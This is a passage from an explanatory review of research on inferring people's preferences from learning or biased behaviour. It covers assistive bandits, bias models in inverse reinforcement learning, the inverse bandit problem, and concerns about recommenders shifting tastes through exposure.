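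In the bandit, treating a person who already knew the payoffs as a learner did less harm than the reverse. Such a person gained 1.46 with a robot that modeled them correctly. They still gained between 0.24 and 1.28 with four of the five robots that modeled them as a learner, but lost 3.09 with the fifth, which modeled them as following the Gittins strategy. In the gridworld, the two mistakes harmed inference about equally.

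### Why a poor strategy can be easy to help

Win-stay-lose-shift is a poor strategy for someone playing alone. An arm that gives a reward 80% of the time is usually an excellent choice, but this player abandons it whenever it fails, which is about one pull in five. Their regret grows in proportion to the length of the game and, judging from the figures above, is about 7.2 over 50 rounds. With a robot that understands the strategy, it falls to 3.5. The best unassisted strategy, the Gittins index, has a regret of 3.2.

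The robot can do this because it can infer every reward from the person's suggestions. If the person suggests the arm the robot has just pulled, that arm gave a reward, and if they suggest another, it did not. The robot can then follow the best bandit strategy itself, treating the suggestions as reports of past rewards rather than as advice. In theory the pair can achieve the best possible regret, and Chan and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to their approximate training method.

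They also prove that some such communication is necessary. For the robot to pull a wrong arm with probability at most f, the person's suggestions must carry at least (1 − f) × log₂N − 1 bits of information about which of the N arms is best. With four arms and an error rate of 10%, that is 0.8 bits. In simulations of 12 strategies, those that revealed more about the best arm in the first five rounds tended to have lower regret when the robot helped (correlation −0.82). Learners with less random strategies were generally easier to help.

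The advantage of win-stay-lose-shift depends on the robot being able to overrule the person. In two variants of the game, the person's choice takes effect whenever the robot sees it. The strategy is less attractive in these variants because the pair loses a round each time the person makes an informative switch away from a good arm.

### Exploring on someone else's behalf

In one of these variants, the robot moves first in each round and either pulls an arm itself or lets the person choose. The trained robot began by pulling all the arms about equally, so that the person could find out what each was worth. It then let the person choose, observed which arm they preferred, and pulled that arm itself for the remaining rounds. A robot trained on the assumption that the person already knew the payoffs skipped this initial exploration.

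The first stage is the most useful thing this robot does for a learner, and the most open to objection. In the model, trying an arm can only reveal what it is worth, but in real life it can also change how much a person likes it, as with an acquired taste. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence for the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like what they encounter often. In one experiment it describes, people repeatedly saw pictures of invented products with different proportions, and each additional exposure raised a proportion's attractiveness by an average of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale.

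In Curmei and colleagues' simplest model of the effect, each exposure moves a person's taste a fixed fraction of the remaining distance towards what they have just seen. If the fraction is a tenth, ten exposures to the same thing cover 65% of the distance. Curmei and colleagues do not claim that the model fits real recommendation data. Exposure can also have the opposite effect. In another study they cite, people's happiness with a song fell by 15 points out of 100 within its first minute. Either effect would mislead a robot that explores and then observes. If the person suggests folk after a dozen folk tracks, the robot can't tell whether it helped them discover a taste they already had or created a new one.

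Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. A robot that explores for someone influences them by this definition even if it only corrects a false belief, because beliefs are part of the "cognitive state" in their model. Their most cautious standard permits a system's behaviour only if the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction under every set of preferences they could come to have. Applied strictly, this standard would forbid the rescue in the small case above, because after the bad first try the person believes the new option is worth nothing, so by their own estimate each further try leaves them 0.5 worse off.

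Most people would overrule this estimate as simply mistaken, which is justified only if the person is learning about a fixed preference, as the bandit model assumes. Another common proposal is to make the robot care only about the current round, so that it has no reason to work on changing anyone. This would also stop it from exploring on a person's behalf, because exploring gives up reward now to gain more later.

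A milder remedy is for the robot to tell the person when it is exploring. In the experiment with invented products, each exposure raised the ratings by only 0.03 points when it drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. If this also holds for a robot's suggestions, a robot that says "this is new, see what you think" should shift tastes less than one that quietly changes the playlist. The person could also refuse the suggestion, which the assistive bandit doesn't allow.

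### What became of the idea

Chan's first version of the project covered more than bandits. Chan recounts in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* that reviewers at a machine learning conference rejected it, partly because most of the experiments were on bandits anyway and the practical lessons were unclear. Narrowing the paper to bandits made theorems easier to prove and got it published, but Chan now thinks it also removed most of what made the original idea interesting. The experiments involved no real people, and a trained network does not give a designer a way to find out how a particular person learns.

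Chan also writes that almost no one in AI safety has built on the paper. Exceptions include Giles and Chan's own work and *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021), which extends the model to people who avoid risk and lets the robot see how variable each arm's payoff is. Chan's main explanation is that models of this kind were too hard to apply to large AI systems. By 2022, developers had adopted a cruder method as standard, training one model to predict people's preferences and a second to score well according to the first. This method doesn't explicitly account for people's uncertainty about what they prefer.

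Giles and Chan had already pointed out that this could matter when people rank examples for such systems, because they may misunderstand the instructions at first and improve as they see more cases. A model that weights their first and last rankings equally makes the same assumption as the observer in the gridworld, although these studies did not measure how much harm the assumption does in ranking tasks.

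## Why imperfect behaviour can reveal more, and how much can be recovered

An observer can learn about someone's preferences only if people with different preferences would behave differently. Perfect choosers often behave alike even when their preferences differ. A listener who likes folk slightly more than jazz and one who can't stand jazz will both play folk every time. If both choose noisily, the listener with the slight preference will play more jazz, and the observer can tell how strongly each prefers folk. The choices of Giles and Chan's learner are also informative, because when and how they change depends on the rewards.

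### Biases that reveal preferences

In *Human irrationality*, Chan and colleagues tested this idea on simulated people who don't learn but have systematic biases. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state to someone who plans perfectly:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

For each action a, the planner adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state s′ and averages over the possible next states. It then takes the action with the highest average. Each bias changes one part of this calculation.

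| Part changed | Bias | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the best action | Boltzmann noise | Chooses better actions more often, but not always |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Illusion of control | Treats likely outcomes as more certain than they are |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Optimism or pessimism | Overrates the chance of good or bad outcomes |
| Rewards | Prospect bias | Is less sensitive to large gains and losses, and weighs losses differently from gains |
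| Adding up rewards | Extremal bias | Cares about the best moment instead of the total |
| Discounting | Myopia (two versions) | Discounts the future too steeply, or plans only a few steps ahead |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Gives extra weight to whatever is close at hand |

The simulations used 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states each had one of four possible rewards, giving 64 candidate reward functions. The observer knew each person's exact bias and computed the posterior after 3, 15 or 30 steps. After 30 steps, every bias except prospect bias, when set to its best level, led to better inference than perfect rationality. Optimism did best, followed by the illusion of control and Boltzmann noise.

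Chan and colleagues picked these settings after seeing the results, and many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse. At the best setting for the illusion of control, the simulated people treated the possible outcomes as almost equally likely, which is closer to the opposite of that illusion. The experiment therefore shows that some distortions help inference at some strengths, not that people's preferences become easier to infer as people become more biased.

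A gridworld with a hole and two rewards shows how optimism can help an observer. In some squares near the hole, a rational walker steps away from the hole whichever reward is larger. An optimistic walker takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can tell which one it is.

Chan and colleagues then simulated a driver merging between two slower cars. The observer had to infer which of four possible weights the driver put on keeping to a target speed. The score is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the observer gave to the true weight, so lower is better. Giving all four weights equal probability would score 1.386.

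| Planning horizon (steps) | Log loss | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way however much speed mattered, so the observer learned almost nothing. The driver who planned only three steps ahead merged normally if speed mattered little, but went off the road to overtake if it mattered a lot. Watching this second driver gave the observer about as much information as narrowing four possibilities to two.

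Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that robots can learn more from them. But in the driving example, the informative behaviour was the dangerous one. The teaching demonstrations in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* seem a safer way to get the same benefit.

They also prove that Boltzmann noise can be far more informative than perfect choice. Suppose one option is worth a positive whole number and the other is worth nothing. A perfect chooser always takes the valuable option, so an observer learns nothing about its exact value, but a Boltzmann chooser sometimes takes the worthless one. The probability of this is different for every value, so an observer who knew it exactly could work out the value.

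In practice, the observer has to estimate the probability from choices. With β = 1, a person takes the worthless option about once in 150 choices if the other is worth 5, and once in 400 if it is worth 6. Telling these rates apart would take a very long record. The proof also helps put Giles and Chan's results in context, because they compared their learner with a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, which can be a much harder standard to beat than a perfect one.

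### The cost of assuming ordinary noise

These benefits depend on the observer knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the observer assume Boltzmann noise instead, inference was often so poor that the observer would have done better to keep its prior. In one gridworld example, a walker who plans at most four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because the other is more than four steps away. The observer concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger, although the walker never considered it.

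An approximate model of the bias was often enough to avoid most of the damage. In many cases, an observer that assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. This was also true when the observer confused the two versions of myopia. But Chan and colleagues caution that learning more from a biased person than from a rational one requires a precise model.

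### How much a learner's exploration reveals

Guo and colleagues worked out how precisely an observer can recover a learner's rewards in a bandit. In Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, the observer sees which options the person chooses but never the payoffs. They recall that Russell asked in 1998 whether an observer could determine a reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning". They show that it can, within limits set by the person's own experience. If the person tries an option n times on average, no method can guarantee an expected error in that option's value below

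(1/16) × min(1/√n, 1)

Seeing the payoffs would not remove this limit, because the average of n noisy payoffs also has an error proportional to 1/√n. To halve the error, the person has to try the option four times as many times.

Good learners make this difficult because they soon try poor options less often. The number of times an efficient learner tries a poor option grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Halving the smallest achievable error after 1,000 rounds would therefore take about a trillion rounds. For two options, Guo and colleagues express the error as roughly proportional to √(gap/regret), where the gap is the difference between the two average payoffs and regret is the reward lost while learning. A person who loses less reward therefore reveals less about the poorer option.

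Guo and colleagues also give methods that nearly reach the limit for two families of bandit strategy. One of these, successive elimination, tries all the remaining options in turn and drops an option for good once its average falls far enough behind the leader's. The margin for dropping an option shrinks as evidence builds up, so the observer can infer how far an option is below the best from how long it lasted. In a game of 10,000 rounds, for example, their formula puts an option that lasted 200 tries about 0.61 below the best, and one that lasted 800 tries about 0.30 below.

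This requires detailed knowledge of the strategy. An observer that knows the strategy's form but not its constants can still recover relative gaps, such as one option being twice as far behind the best as another. Guo and colleagues tested their method on simulated experiments with up to 20 ways of charging a battery, and the estimates improved as the record grew. Software that runs experiments often follows strategies like these. People are less predictable, and Guo and colleagues leave strategies that choose at random to future work.

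### Why low regret is not enough

Ideally, the observer would need to know only that the person learns well, whatever their strategy. Learning well can be defined as having an average regret per round that shrinks towards zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that knowing this is enough to identify the best action but not the full reward function.

The observer assumes that the person's most recent action is the best one, and so copies the person one round late. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's regret exceeds the person's by at most one unit of reward.

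The proof that the observer can't recover the rest uses a person who always picks option 1. Suppose there are two options, worth either 0.5 each or 1 and 0. In both cases the person has no regret and the observer sees the same choices. Plotted as points, the two reward functions are 0.71 apart, so any estimate must be at least 0.35 away from one of them. This is true in every round, so watching for longer doesn't help.

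An example from Guo and colleagues answers the objection that this person isn't learning at all and has no regret only because option 1 happens to be best. Their explore-then-commit learner chooses at random for a fixed period and then stays with whichever option did best. Its average regret shrinks towards zero in every bandit.

In a game of 1,000 rounds, such a learner might explore for 100 rounds and commit for 900. The record would look much the same whether the best option was ahead by 0.3 or by 0.6, because the random choices don't depend on the payoffs. So the observer finds out only which option won, even though the learner finds out a lot from those 100 rounds. An observer can learn more than this from exploration only if what the person tries next depends on what they have found so far.

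### When counting choices is enough

Abdel Sadek and colleagues have a more encouraging result for people whose choices converge to the Boltzmann rule with the true values. In that case the observer can simply count choices. For two options, their formula gives

estimated gap = (1/β) × ln(choices of the better option / choices of the other)

The formula treats every choice as if the person had known the values from the start. Its estimate still approaches the true gap as long as the average error in the person's own estimates shrinks towards zero.

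Suppose β = 1 and folk is worth 1 more than jazz. The listener is indifferent for the first 50 tracks and chooses at random. After that they know both values and play folk with probability 0.73. If they play 50 more tracks, folk makes up about 62 of the 100, and the estimated gap is 0.47, less than half the true gap. If they play 1,000 more instead, the estimate is 0.94, because the random choices are less than 5% of the tracks played.

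In the gridworld, by contrast, an observer who ignored learning barely improved on its prior. Much of the difference may come from how long the observer watches compared with how long the person takes to learn. Suppose an observer assumes that this listener's taste was settled from the start and considers only two possible gaps, 0.5 and 1. After 100 tracks with the proportions above, its posterior favours the wrong gap by about 23 to 1. It takes about 170 settled tracks to cancel the effect of the 50 random ones and return to even odds. After 1,000 settled tracks, the observer is practically certain of the right gap.

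The gridworld walker has more to learn than this listener, because each action has a different value in every square. Giles and Chan note that their learner may never converge if it explores too little. The same is true of the greedy learner in the bandit paper, who gives up on the better option after one bad try, so counting that person's choices would never reveal that the option is better.

Even when the person converges, the observer can recover only β times the gap from the counts. A listener with β = 2 and a gap of 0.5 would settle into the same proportions, so the observer has to know β from somewhere else. The proven guarantee is also loose. For the record of 1,050 tracks, it allows an error of about 1.2 in each genre's value at 95% confidence, which is more than the gap itself, though chance would typically shift the estimated gap by only about 0.07.

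Guo and colleagues found that, for efficient learners, the error never disappears if the observer applies one general formula to the number of tries without using the details of the learner's strategy. Boltzmann choosers' preferences are easier to infer because they never stop making mistakes, and those mistakes let the observer measure the gap. With β = 1, the settled listener still plays jazz 27% of the time, so their regret keeps growing at a steady rate.

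### Other assumptions about how people learn

Tasks with many steps need a model of how the person's behaviour improves. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, assume the behaviour gets better over time. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, object that people make mistakes and sometimes get worse. They assume instead that the person adjusts their behaviour in the direction that raises expected reward fastest, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, drop the weighted-sum assumption but assume the observer knows how large the adjustments are.

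Researchers in this area have sometimes overlooked one another's work. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the 2019 bandit paper by Chan and colleagues the closest to their own, but write that it contains "no explicit learning about the reward function itself". This is true of its theorems, which are about helping the person, but Chan and colleagues also define the problem of inferring rewards from a bandit learner's choices, call it the inverse bandit problem, and run an experiment on it. Guo and colleagues cite the paper too, yet present the inverse bandit problem as new. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite neither Guo and colleagues nor Giles and Chan, who ask almost the same question.

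In the overlooked experiment, the observer learned more from people who already knew what they liked. After five choices, the observer's log-density for the true payoffs was 1.55 for such a person, compared with at most 0.95 for a learner. A learner may therefore reveal less than someone with settled preferences when the record is short and the choices are simple.

### Recovering beliefs instead of values

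Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover what the learner currently believes the options are worth, which can be far from their true value. Someone whose first folk record was poor may believe folk is worth nothing to them, although they would love most of it. An observer that recovered this belief perfectly could predict their next choice, but a recommender that acted on it would repeat their mistake. Guo and colleagues' observer tries to recover the true values, and succeeds only to the extent that experience has brought the person's beliefs close to the truth.

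The method applies to learners who choose partly at random, picking an option more often when they believe it is better or are less certain about it. The observer must know how uncertain the learner was at the start and how noisy the rewards are. It can then work out the learner's current uncertainty from how often they have tried each option, and use the probability of each choice to calculate how much better the learner believes one option is than another.

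Suppose a learner chooses folk 80% of the time after trying folk eight times and jazz three times. In one version of the model, with a standard deviation of 1 for both the initial uncertainty and the noise, the learner believes that folk is better by about 0.70. If they had tried folk 99 times and jazz 24 times, the same 80% would mean they believe folk is better by only 0.25. An experienced learner is more certain, so a smaller believed difference is enough to make them choose folk just as often.

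The calculation becomes unreliable once the learner has nearly settled on one option. Choosing folk 99% of the time implies quite different beliefs from choosing it 99.9% of the time, but the two look almost the same in a record of ordinary length. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only the rounds in which the learner is still exploring.

The observer also needs a good estimate of the choice probabilities at each stage, which a single choice can't provide. One solution is to assume that the learner makes many choices before updating their beliefs. In the simulations that tested this, the learner made at least 500 choices between updates. People usually update their beliefs much sooner, so an observer of real people would probably need a model of how their choice probabilities change over time.
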